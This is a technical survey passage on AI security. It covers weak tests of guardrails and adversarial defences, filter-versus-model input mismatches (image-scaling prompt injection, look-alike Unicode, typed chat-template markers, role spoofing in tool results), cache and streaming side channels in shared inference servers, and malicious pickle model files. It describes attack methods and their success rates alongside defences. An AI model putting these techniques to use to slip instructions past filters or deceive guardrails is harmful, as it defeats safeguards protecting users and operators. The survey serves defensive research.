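A tester can make this mistake by using published code unmodified. ECSO, another defence, asks the model to check its own answer and rewrite it if necessary. Its reference code has a single field for the prompt, so it cannot distinguish what the attacker sent from the original request in the benchmark. In the most extreme case, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ECSO appeared to cut the attacker's success rate by 63 percentage points. When it received only what the attacker had sent, the cut was 3 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers also found that a widely used benchmark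 stores both texts side by side without labelling them. They found no published result that this had inflated.

The share of requests a guardrail blocks can overstate its benefit. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 disguised requests but lowered the attacker's success rate by only 9 to 20 percentage points compared with no guardrail, presumably because the model would have refused some of those requests anyway. In the faulty test, the reduction appeared to be 38 to 59 points. The researchers devised this analysis after collecting their first data, but then stated their predictions in advance and confirmed them on 20 new combinations of settings.

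In 2025, adaptive tests of published defences for image classifiers and language models again showed much less protection than the original evaluations had reported. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested their own defence against both fixed and adaptive attacks. It protects a language model that answers questions from a document collection in which an attacker has planted false documents. Against a fixed, published attack, the defence reduced the attacker's success rate from 79% to 1%. When the attacker adapted the documents to avoid the first filter, the success rate was 62% with the defence and 56% without any defence.

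### Checks on the test itself

Simple checks would have exposed each of these errors. A test that fails any of these checks needs to be fixed before anyone relies on its result. It may still be too weak even if it passes them all, as Athalye and colleagues say of their own list of warning signs.

- Remove the limit on the attacker. The attack should then always succeed. The ballot network that stayed at 100% fails this check, and the grey-square argument applies the same idea to Sabre.
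- Raise the limit and the number of steps. Neither should help the defence, apart from small random variations. The second ballot network's accuracy rose from 16.8% to 64.7% as the limit grew.
- Compare the result with the accuracy without an attack. Sabre's rise from 83% to 94% shows that the attack was not working.
- Try weaker attacks. If random changes, a single large step or a method that uses no gradients does better than many gradient steps, the gradient attack is stuck.
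- Record the gradient at every step and count the zeros. This is how Mahmood and colleagues traced their problem to softmax.
- Run the attack on a model with a known weakness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues used a published method that retrains the last layer so that every test picture has a misclassified neighbour within the limit. The attack from the defence's original evaluation found only 60% of them.
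- Recompute the size of the change independently. After their bug, the same researchers had the attack save its final pictures to disk. A separate program then loaded them and tested them against the original defence and data. Comparing each saved picture with its original would have exposed a change of 160/255 at once.
- For a guardrail, record which component refused each request, and give the guardrail only what the attacker sent. Test the model without the guardrail, and the whole system on harmless requests. On Google's Gemini models, the setup with the best safety score in the 2026 study also refused between 74% and 100% of harmless requests.

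## When a filter and the model read different inputs

In the guardrail tests described above, a text-only filter blocked nothing when the harmful request was in a picture, because it never received the picture. The mismatch can be harder to spot when the filter and the model receive the same file. They may still read different things in it, because each uses its own software to turn the file into numbers.

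Let $F(x)$ be what the filter reads when someone sends the input $x$, and $P(x)$ what the model reads. The filter has a blind spot if there are two inputs $x$ and $x'$ with

$$F(x)=F(x') \quad\text{but}\quad P(x)\neq P(x').$$

The filter must then treat both inputs alike, even if the model receives a harmful instruction in only one of them. This cannot happen if $F$ and $P$ are the same. The filter and the model may each work as specified, so the mismatch is often a configuration flaw introduced by whoever connected them.

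Web engineers know the same problem as HTTP request smuggling. Requests to a website often pass through an intermediary that inspects them before they reach the server. Both programs have to work out where one request ends and the next begins. *HTTP Request Smuggling in 2020* (Klein, 2020) describes how an attacker sends a non-standard stream that the two programs divide differently, so that the server acts on a request the intermediary did not recognise as a request. MITRE gives the example of a message that contains two conflicting values for its length. PortSwigger's *HTTP/1.1 must die* (2025) lists four ways programs determine that length, and argues that the defences so far have only made the problem look solved.

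### From a file to the model's input

Suppose an AI assistant reads an email with a picture attached. The server typically takes these steps, although the order varies.

| Step | What the server does | What a filter placed before this step can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Turns bytes into characters and pixels | Text that the filter decodes differently |
| Resizing | Shrinks the picture to a size the model accepts | A picture that looks different when small |
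| Unicode normalisation | Replaces some variant characters with standard ones | A forbidden word written with variant characters |
| Chat template | Adds markers that show whether the system, the user or a tool sent each message | Text in the email that imitates these markers |
| Tokenisation | Cuts the text into tokens, short pieces that each have a number | Text that turns into a reserved token |

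An operator can put a filter at any of these points. A firewall may read the undecoded bytes, and a human moderator usually sees the full-size image. A guardrail model often receives the text before the template is applied, then runs its own tokeniser.

### Pictures that change when they shrink

Many image classifiers accept only one size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so the software around them shrinks larger pictures. The simplest method keeps some pixels and discards the rest. Take a row of eight pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a 4-to-1 resize that keeps the first pixel of every four:

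$$20,\,240,\,240,\,240,\;\;20,\,240,\,240,\,240 \;\longrightarrow\; 20,\,20 .$$

A person looking at the full-size row sees mostly white, with an average brightness of 185, but the model receives two nearly black pixels. If the software shrinks the picture by a factor of four in both directions, it keeps one pixel in 16, so an attacker who controls those pixels, about 6% of the total, controls the model's entire input. More elaborate methods blend neighbouring pixels, but the common ones still give some pixels much more weight than others. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) identifies this unequal weighting as the root cause of these attacks.

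*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) set out the attack, and Xiao, Chen and colleagues automated it in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019). They found that nearly all the default resizing methods in three popular machine-learning frameworks were vulnerable. One of their pictures looked like a sheep, but Baidu's image recognition service labelled it "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94. Their attack also worked against services from Microsoft, Aliyun and Tencent, although they had not been told how those services resized pictures. The attack takes effect before the picture reaches the model, so it does not depend on which model the operator uses. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) points out that the attack can also be reversed, so that people see restricted content in a picture that the machine marks as harmless.

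Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) used the technique for prompt injection. The security company made pictures that looked harmless at full size but showed written instructions once the system shrank them. One such picture got Google's Gemini command-line tool to send a user's calendar data to an outside email address. This attack also relied on a second weakness, a default configuration that let the tool use connected services without asking the user. The company demonstrated the scaling attack on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant and several other products, including Vertex AI Studio, which showed the user the full-size picture instead of the version the model received. It did not report success rates.

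Libraries can resize the same image differently even when they use a method with the same name, and Trail of Bits had to identify which version each product used before attacking it. If a filter shrinks a picture with one library and the model's input is resized with another, the filter may therefore check a different image from the one the model receives.

Area scaling averages all the pixels in each group. In the example it gives 185, which matches what a person sees. In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) developed a defence that they say stops every variant of the attack, and tested it against attackers who adapted to it. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) report in *Certified Interface Aliases* that the 2020 paper also found area scaling resistant.

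Averaging also loses information. The groups 0, 100, 0, 100 and 50, 50, 50, 50 both become 50, so the model cannot distinguish stripes from plain grey. Cakiroglu and colleagues used this kind of collision to make pairs of pictures that have different correct answers but reach the model as the same numbers. This worked for 17 of the 20 preprocessing configurations they examined. For the other three, they showed only that their own construction method could not work. Area scaling can keep an attacker from planting a hidden picture, but a reviewer who notices a detail at full size still cannot assume that the model received it.

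Other images change meaning when resized, and generic preprocessing does not prevent this. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026), 68% of 70 attack images succeeded without a defence, and 67% to 69% succeeded after generic preprocessing. A detector called ScaleGuard did better, stopping 11 otherwise successful attacks in a test with 40 new images, even after the attacker had studied it and adapted.

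### Look-alike characters and different tokens

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often allows several ways of writing what looks like the same text. The letter Å can be one character, or an A followed by a separate ring. Normalisation converts such variants to a single form. *Stringalign* (2026) shows that the NFC form joins the A and the ring, while the more aggressive NFKC also turns a Gothic-style T into an ordinary one. No normalisation form turns the Cyrillic letter а into the Latin a, because they are different letters that look alike. Unicode also includes zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen.

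In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) measured how much such characters affect classifiers. They studied nine detectors of AI-written text, which, like guardrails, have to classify text that someone may have altered. They set each detector to flag 1% of human-written documents. When they inserted zero-width characters, one detector flagged 98% of human-written documents, and the share of AI-written documents that another caught fell from 23% to zero.

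Shill and Nandi's simple repair removed the zero-width characters, replaced look-alikes using a table of 47 pairs and applied NFKC. The first detector's false accusations fell back to 1%, and 97% of the documents with inserted characters returned to their original bytes. Unicode's full list of look-alikes worked less well overall. It removed 98% of the substituted look-alikes, compared with 61.8% for the small table, but it did not restore detection, and it raised false accusations on unaltered text for four of the nine detectors. The full list presumably changes many characters that nobody has tampered with.

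Developers also have to decide when to normalise text. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another detector of AI-written text, works better when developers train it on raw text and normalise only the text it later examines. Normalising the training data removes the altered examples the classifier could have learned from.

If only the filter receives the cleaned text, the mismatch remains because the model still reads the original. The operator has to pass the cleaned text to the model too, but cleaning can damage legitimate text. Persian spelling and many emoji, for example, use zero-width characters.

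A filter and the model can receive the same characters but split them into different tokens. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that 20 tokens for DeBERTa, a common basis for text classifiers, became about 35 for the guardrail model Llama Guard. This was an average over 100 random sequences, so ordinary sentences may differ less. Different tokens do not necessarily hide any of the text from either program, but a classifier trained on words split in the usual way may not recognise the same words when they are split unusually. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) says that Meta gave its PromptGuard 2 filter a hardened tokeniser for this reason.

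A message may also produce different tokens on its own than inside a template, because a tokeniser can merge the end of the message with the start of whatever follows. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) found that correcting this and similar mistakes in attack-testing code raised the attacks' success rate by up to 28% on some models.

A filter may also stop reading before the model does. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation, the filter can read only 512 tokens at a time, and operators should split longer prompts and scan every piece. If they truncate the filter's input instead, the model reads text that the filter never checked.

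### Markers that an attacker can type

A language model receives the system's instructions, the user's messages and the results of its tools as one sequence of tokens. The chat template separates them with reserved tokens, which only the server is supposed to insert. Each reserved token also has a text spelling, which anyone can look up for models with published weights. If the tokeniser converts that spelling into the reserved token wherever it occurs, an attacker can write it in an email to end one message and begin another. The filter then checks the text as one email, but the model processes it as an email followed by an instruction from the user or the system.

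Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, tested 256 tokenisers from the most downloaded models on a public hub, and all of them allowed this. The usual fix is an option that encodes reserved markers in messages as ordinary text, but 56.6% of the tokenisers were still vulnerable with it on. The option covers only markers that the model's developers have declared "special", and many developers had not declared the markers around tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning. It failed for 84.7% of the 59 Qwen models but for none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, found the same gap in 33 of 67 distinct tokeniser configurations.

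Zhan and colleagues also measured how much the reserved token contributes to an attack. They gave models a tool result containing a fake system message that told them to use a harmful tool. The text was identical each time, but its markers reached the model either as reserved tokens or as ordinary text. Encoding the markers as ordinary text takes more tokens, so they also tested the effect of extra tokens alone, which changed the success rate by at most 1.7 percentage points. In the last column, the attacker knew that the server encoded the markers as ordinary text and tried more than 100 other spellings.

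| Model | Attack success with reserved tokens | With ordinary text | With ordinary text, after a search for other spellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 81.2% |

The last column comes from a separate set of cases, so small differences from the other columns mean little. On three of the models, the best spelling used ordinary tokens with internal representations similar to those of the reserved tokens. Qwen3-8B was an exception from the start because its reasoning identified the fake message from its wording. When the researchers suppressed that reasoning, the success rate with ordinary text fell to 35.8%.

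In tests by Yang and colleagues, reserved tokens mattered much more when the system's instructions told the model to treat the user's text as data. With those instructions, Llama-3.1-8B obeyed a plain injection only 4.1% of the time. It obeyed a fake user message 98.3% of the time with reserved tokens and 50% without them. Zhan and colleagues measured a similar drop on the same model. Without those instructions, the fake message succeeded 99.9% of the time with reserved tokens and 92.8% without them. The tokens had little left to add in that test because the injected instruction already succeeded 62.5% of the time with no markers at all.

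Some operators delete or replace the markers in messages. This blocks the reserved tokens but damages legitimate text, such as a programmer's question about a chat template. Yang and colleagues asked models 200 questions about text containing markers. The models answered 8.5% correctly with no defence, 2.2% when the server deleted the markers and 23% when it replaced them with a placeholder.

Their own repair raised this to 59.9%. The server writes the template's reserved tokens directly as numbers and processes everything else with a copy of the tokeniser that can't turn any text into a reserved token. Accuracy on ordinary tasks was practically unchanged, at 88.9% against 89.1%. However, attacks using fake system messages succeeded 68% of the time, up from 46.9%, because the same text now stayed inside the user's message, which the model was already following.

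A model can treat fake role markers as real even when the tokeniser correctly handles them as ordinary text, and no change to the tokeniser will remove this weakness in the model. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested leading commercial models with tool results that contained such markers, followed by requests in a user's style. GPT-5.4 carried out 47.8% of the malicious tasks it received this way, and 49.8% when the user asked for them directly. For Claude Opus 5 the figures were 29.7% and 28.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most resistant, at 22% and 34.8%. The test let the attacker insert any characters, some of which a real tool might block.

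### Giving the filter the model's input

The most direct fix is to decode, resize and normalise each input once, then give the result to both the filter and the model. The filter has to accept the model's image size and text format, which a ready-made product may not do. If the filter only works with its own tokeniser, the operator can at least test whether the filter and the model handle unusual characters the same way, as *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends. The operator also has to repeat the tests whenever the filter or the model changes.

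A filter can instead examine the tokens that the model is about to read. *Broken-Token* (2025) counts the characters per token, because text in a cipher or other disguise breaks into many short pieces. This adds almost no computation, since the server has to tokenise the text anyway, but a language or notation that the tokeniser handles poorly could look just as suspicious. Edelman and colleagues read the model's internal values to find out which sender the model attributes each passage to. If it attributes part of a tool result to the user, the filter raises an alarm. This method separated attacks from clean conversations almost perfectly in their tests, but only someone with access to the model's internals can use it.

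However, a filter that reads only the final tokens can miss evidence of an attack, because normalisation may already have removed the invisible characters that would have revealed it. *Unvalidated Trust* argues that it is too late to start checking after tokenisation. It recommends comparing the raw text with the normalised version and logging every character that normalisation removes. An operator can do this as well as filtering the final input, but must then run and maintain two checks.

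Trail of Bits advises operators to limit the size of uploaded pictures instead of shrinking them. If a system must transform a picture, it should show the user the result, even in a command-line tool. A preview helps only if somebody looks at it, so it doesn't protect an assistant that processes a mailbox unattended. The company therefore considers limits on what a model may do after a successful attack a stronger defence than any change to the resizing.

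## Data leaks between users of a shared inference server

Running a large language model is expensive, so providers usually serve many customers from the same machines. The inference server, the software that runs a trained model and answers requests to it, cuts costs further by sharing work between requests. Each way of sharing work relies on an assumption about how well the server keeps users apart. If that assumption is false, one user can learn about another's data or change another's answers without breaking into any system. Later sections cover memory errors and missing access control in the same software, which can expose data more directly.

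The server handles a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt and, for each token, computes and stores numbers called keys and values, which it needs to process later tokens. It then produces the answer one token at a time, reusing the stored numbers.

| Shortcut | What the server does | Isolation assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Batching | Processes several users' requests together | One request cannot affect the answer to another |
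| Prefix caching | Stores the keys and values of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins with the same text | Users cannot tell what others have sent, and the server never reuses numbers from different text |
| Streaming | Sends each token as soon as it is ready | Someone who sees only encrypted traffic learns nothing about the conversation |

### A faster first token

In most language models, each token depends only on the tokens before it, so two prompts that begin "Draft an email to my manager John Doe" need the same keys and values for those words, whatever comes next. If the server has stored these keys and values, it can skip computing them and the first token of the answer arrives sooner, which creates a timing side channel.

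Responses can be much faster when the prompt is already cached. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, sent the same 5,000-token prompt 25 times in a row to an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. Nineteen responses took between 0.076 and 0.280 seconds, and the other six took between 0.032 and 0.039 seconds. The first fast response came on the tenth attempt, possibly because OpenAI spread the requests over several servers with separate caches.

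When customers share a cache, an attacker can send a guess at someone else's prompt and time the response. A fast response suggests that another customer recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

### An audit of 17 providers

Gu and colleagues turned this into a statistical test. One account, the "victim", sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account, the "attacker", then sent a prompt that shared the first 95% of those letters, and the researchers timed the response. For comparison, they also timed prompts that were entirely new. They collected 250 timings of each kind and calculated

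$$D=\max_t\bigl(F_{\text{shared}}(t)-F_{\text{new}}(t)\bigr),$$

where $F(t)$ is the share of responses that arrive within $t$ seconds. Without caching, the two sets of timings differ only by chance and $D$ is small. The researchers reported caching only if chance would produce so large a gap less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 timings of each kind, that takes a $D$ of just under 0.3. A test cost at most about $8.

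In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of 17 providers. Seven shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, this affected only the embedding model. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as documented. Gu and colleagues informed the providers that October, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation.

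A negative result from a timing test does not rule out caching. DeepSeek's responses included the number of tokens that came from the cache, yet the test found no difference in timing.

Confirming a guess is much easier than recovering an unknown prompt. Gu and colleagues tried to recover prompts token by token and failed, because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, since the first attempt puts the attacker's guess in the cache and makes later attempts fast. They also considered an earlier simulated attack unlikely to threaten real services, because it needed more than 200 measurements per token and a way to clear the cache. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports that this attack and two others succeed up to 100% of the time against unprotected copies of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source inference servers. Success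 rates vary with the type of cache and the structure of the prompt. Templates are the most exposed, because an attacker who knows all the text except a customer's name has few possibilities to try.

Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the timing gap grew with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and shrank on faster processors. On a busy server, waiting times hid the gap almost completely. Gu and colleagues had found no clear effect of model size at Fireworks, perhaps because a commercial provider gives larger models more hardware.

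### Reusing the wrong computation

A cache can also return the wrong entry. vLLM cuts each prompt into blocks of tokens and labels each block with a hash, a short number computed from its contents. If $b_i$ is the $i$-th block and $H$ the hash function, the label is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\,b_i).$$

Each label therefore depends on all the text so far. When a new prompt produces a label that is already in the cache, vLLM reuses the stored keys and values without comparing the text. This is safe only if different texts never have the same label.

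vLLM used Python's built-in hash function, whose designers meant it for ordinary lookup tables. Such a table can tolerate a collision, in which two entries have the same hash, because the program then compares the entries themselves. vLLM had no second check, so it needed a collision-resistant hash, for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. SHA-256 is a common example.

A change in Python made the flaw easier to exploit. The first block has no predecessor, so vLLM used Python's empty value, None, in place of the missing label. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, the hash of None became a predictable constant in Python 3.12. An attacker who knew a prompt that others used could look for a different text with the same label and send it first. The server would then use keys and values computed from the attacker's text to answer the other users' prompt.

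Accidental collisions are extremely rare. The vLLM developers' advisory, which CIRCL's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025) reproduces, estimates one in a trillion requests for a cache of 50,000 messages with an average length of 300. A 64-bit hash gives about the same figure:

$$\frac{2^{64}}{50{,}000\times 300}\approx 1.2\times10^{12}.$$

This calculation assumes that hashes are spread evenly and doesn't account for an attacker who searches for a collision. MITRE's *vLLM using built-in hash() from Python 3.12 leads to predictable hash collisions* (2025) nevertheless rates the severity low, at 2.6 out of 10, because the attack is complex and can only corrupt answers. Kodem's *CVE-2025-25183* lists version 0.7.2 as the first fixed version.

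### Topics revealed by encrypted traffic

Prefix caching exposes users to other customers of the same server. Streaming exposes them to anyone who can watch their network connection, such as an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, hides what a message contains but not how long it is:

$$\text{size(encrypted)} = \text{size(original)} + \text{constant}.$$

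If the server sends each token in its own message, the message sizes reveal the length of each token. An answer that begins "Yes", ",", " money" produces messages of 3, 1 and 6 characters, each plus a constant overhead. TLS is still working as specified, because it does not guarantee to hide the size or timing of messages.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether these patterns reveal the topic of a conversation. They used a language model to generate 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and asked the model under test each version 100 times. They also asked it 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the encrypted answers and trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the sizes and timings alone. They held out 20 versions of the question for testing.

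Each classifier's score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations on the topic that it flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models tested. The lowest score was 71.2%, on Amazon's Nova Lite. Sizes usually revealed more about the topic than timings did.

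In real traffic, the topic would be much rarer. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the precision for one conversation on the topic among 10,000 others. If $r$ is the recall and $f$ the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier wrongly flags,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r}{r+10{,}000\,f}.$$

For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or report 100% precision while detecting up to 20% of the conversations on the topic. The published figures imply that they tested only about 2,340 unrelated questions. If none of these causes a false alarm, the formula gives 100% precision. A single false alarm raises the false-alarm rate $f$ to about 0.043%, which lowers precision to 10.5% at a recall of 50% and to 4.5% at a recall of 20%. Several models have a precision of exactly 10.5% in the published results. The perfect scores therefore show that false alarms are rare, but not that an eavesdropper watching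 millions of conversations would have none. McDonald and Bar Or warn that the precision figures are projections, though they expect attackers with more data to do better.

Researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not reply. According to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), OpenAI, and later Azure, added a field of random text of varying length to each streamed message, and Mistral added a similar field.

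McDonald and Bar Or measured this repair and two others on GPT-4o mini, one of the models on which the repairs worked least well.

| Repair | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding in each message (on Azure) | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger messages |
| Five tokens per message (simulated) | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Fake messages at random intervals (simulated) | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

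Microsoft considers the padded traffic no longer a practical risk, although padding lowered the score by less than five points. The projections partly support this view. In the main experiment, an unpadded Azure model with a similar score of 93.4% had a projected precision of only 2.3% at 10% recall, but 100% at 5% recall. Padding also leaves the timing unchanged. Sending several tokens together worked better on most other models, but Alibaba's Qwen models already sent more than four at a time and still scored about 99%.

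Response timing reveals more when the server uses speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks them. Correctly guessed tokens arrive in groups, so their timing depends on the text. In *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, Schneier quotes a study in which an eavesdropper identified a user's prompt from a set of 50 with more than 75% accuracy against each of four such methods, compared with 2% for random guessing. When the model's answers were more random, accuracy against one method fell to 24%.

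### Competing for the same expert

Batching normally leaves each user's answer unaffected by the others, apart from small rounding differences. This can fail in a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. To avoid overloading one expert, some designs limit how many tokens each can process per batch. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual limit as

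$$\text{capacity}=\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{k\,C\,N}{n}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $n$ the number of experts, $k$ the number of experts per token and $C$ the spare capacity. Suppose an expert has room for two tokens and the server fills places in the order of the batch. If an attacker's request comes first and sends two tokens to that expert, a later user's tokens find it full. They skip the expert, and the user's answer may change.

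Hayes and colleagues demonstrated this on Mixtral, an open model with eight experts per layer, two of which process each token. Their batch held eight requests of 12 tokens each, 96 in total, and they limited each expert to 38 tokens. The attacker controlled the first seven requests, and the last was the victim's, which asked for 1+1. By the 60th round of random changes to the attacker's text, the attacker's tokens had filled one expert and the model's most likely answer to the victim had changed from 2 to 1.

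The attack requires several conditions:

- The experts have limited capacity. Mixtral's default has no limit, so the researchers had to add one. The attack failed once each expert could take half the tokens in the batch.
- The server assigns places in the order of the batch, and the victim's request comes late. When the victim came first, the attack failed.
- The attacker's requests land in the victim's batch. In the demonstration, they made up the rest of it.
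- The attacker can see how the model's scores for the victim's answer change, at least while preparing the attack.

Text prepared to change the answer to one sum also changed the answer to another, so the last condition may not have to hold for every victim. But the researchers call the experiment a toy setting and are unsure whether deployed models are at risk. Removing the capacity limit prevents the attack but wastes computation. Shuffling the batch adds little overhead and stopped the attack in their test, but does not guarantee protection.

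### The ChatGPT cache bug of March 2023

The best-known leak between users of an AI service came from outside the model. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces it to redis-py, an open-source library that connected ChatGPT's web server to a cache of user information.

The library kept a pool of open connections and reused them. On each connection, requests went out in one queue and replies came back in another. If the server asked for Anna's details but cancelled the request before reading the reply, the library returned the connection to the pool with Anna's details still waiting in it. When the server next used that connection to ask for Ben's details, it read Anna's instead.

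Usually the leftover reply was of the wrong type and caused an error, but when the type matched, the server accepted the data. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a change that accidentally caused many more cancellations. Some users then saw the titles of other people's chats. Users may also have been able to see the details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window: their name, email and payment address, and the last four digits and expiry date of their credit card. OpenAI believes that very few people's data reached someone else.

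OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, patched the library and added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. Such a check protects against any fault that mixes up replies, including undiscovered ones. vLLM's cache had no comparable check on the text behind each label.

### What separation costs

The simplest protection against timing attacks on a prompt cache is to give each user a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expected this to reduce performance only a little, since unrelated users seldom send the same long text. Pennas and colleagues cite measurements in which up to 30% of requests reused text from other users. In their own tests, separate caches did not reduce performance when users repeated only their own prompts, but removed all reuse when users repeated only each other's.

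Commercial providers use coarser boundaries. Pennas and colleagues report that OpenAI separates caches by organisation, Anthropic by workspace, Azure by subscription, Amazon by account and Google by project. This does not protect a company's customers from one another if its chatbot runs through a single account. vLLM shares its cache among all users by default. After a report of the timing leak (CVE-2025-46570), its developers added an optional salt, a value mixed into the cache labels so that only requests with the same salt can share entries. An operator who serves several customers has to enable this to keep their cache entries separate.

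Pennas and colleagues built a system that preserves more of the cache sharing between users. It records who created each cache entry. When a second user reuses an entry, the system marks it and stops other users from reusing the entries that follow it. Reuse was up to 70% higher and latency up to 30% lower than with separate caches. But an attacker who correctly guesses the text before anyone else has reused it still gets a fast response. The system failed to protect about 4% of prompts that contained private information, and Pennas and colleagues recommend separate caches where security must be complete.

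*Governing the KV Cache* proposes adding a secret salt for each user only where prompts begin to differ. Users can then share the cached version of a company's standard instructions, while the personal text after them stays separate. This keeps an estimated 93% of the savings from full sharing. The server has to place the boundary correctly, because any private text before it is still shared.

Constant response times hide cache hits from attackers, but users lose the speed gained from caching, even though the provider still saves computation. *Mirage* (2026) notes that hiding hits completely means delaying them to match the slowest misses. In the OpenAI timings above, a response that was ready in 0.034 seconds would have had to wait until 0.280 seconds, longer than most uncached responses took. Random delays slow responses less, but Pennas and colleagues warn that attackers can often amplify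 the small timing differences that remain.

*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) lists two further options. Limiting how often each user can send requests slows guessing, and turning off streaming hides the timing of individual tokens. But without streaming, users see nothing until the whole answer is ready.

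## Unsafe handling of model files and messages

AI developers routinely load files made by strangers, because training a large model costs far more than downloading one. To share a model, its author serialises it, turning the objects in a program's memory into bytes. The recipient's program deserialises the bytes to rebuild the objects. Inference servers do the same with messages between their own processes. Every such file or message crosses a trust boundary, and some formats let the sender run code of their choice on the recipient's computer.

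### Why a pickle file can run code

Python's built-in format for storing objects is called pickle. A pickle file is a small program for a simple machine that keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile from which it takes the most recent item first. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, give the example of a library that stores a model's weights in a separate file. Loading the model involves these steps:

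1. The machine imports the library's function for reading weights and puts it on the stack.
2. It puts the name of the weights file on the stack.
3. It calls the function with that name and puts the weights on the stack.
4. It stops and hands the finished object to the program.

Pickle allows such calls because it has to rebuild almost any Python object, and many need their own code for this. But whoever writes the file chooses the function, and by default pickle will import any function it can find on the computer, including ones that run operating-system commands. The call happens during loading, so checking the object afterwards is too late.

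Researchers have publicised this danger since 2011. Attackers have nonetheless uploaded malicious pickle models to Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. These models steal login details or give an outsider control of the user's machine. The PyTorch forum post *BC-Breaking Change*, by mikaylagawarecki, also cites a ByteDance intern who attacked the company's training of large models by planting code in saved copies of them.

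In September 2022, Hugging Face released an alternative, safetensors, whose files contain no instructions. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), each file begins with a text header of at most 100 MB that describes each tensor (an array of numbers), followed by the numbers themselves. The loader only has to look up each tensor's location and copy its values. The format cannot store arbitrary objects or the model's program, so the recipient has to get the program elsewhere.

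### How common pickle still is

Safetensors is now the default on Hugging Face, but some repositories still contain pickle models. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%). The most popular, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

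In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle in about 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. The difference between the two figures does not measure a decline, because the earlier study included repositories of any age and identified formats by file extension. New models probably use pickle less often, but people still download older ones.

Repositories containing pickle files had 2.1 billion downloads a month in the earlier study. About 1.7 billion of these came from repositories that also offered safetensors files, so many users may have loaded the safer file. Developers who convert a model often leave the pickle version in place for older software.

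### Scanners and their lists

A scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and checks the functions they import against a list. A scanner that uses a denylist flags functions known to be dangerous and accepts all others, so it may miss an attack that uses an unlisted function. One that uses an allowlist accepts only functions known to be safe, so it may reject a harmless model because it uses a function not on the list.

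Denylists are hard to complete because Python has so many functions, and an attacker can also reach a listed function indirectly. Kellas and colleagues demonstrated both problems with two malicious test models that passed two leading scanners.

Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on 706 harmless files and two kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker packages the pickle data so that the machine-learning library finds it but the scanner does not. The second exploits pickle's extension registry, a table that lets a file refer to a function by number. A malicious file can first change the table so that a harmless-looking number refers to a dangerous function.

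| Scanner | Type of list | Harmless files wrongly flagged, of those it could read | Packaging attack | Registry attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 4.2% | not scanned | missed |
| PickleScan | Both | 25.4% | not scanned | flagged |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 99.6% | not scanned | not scanned |

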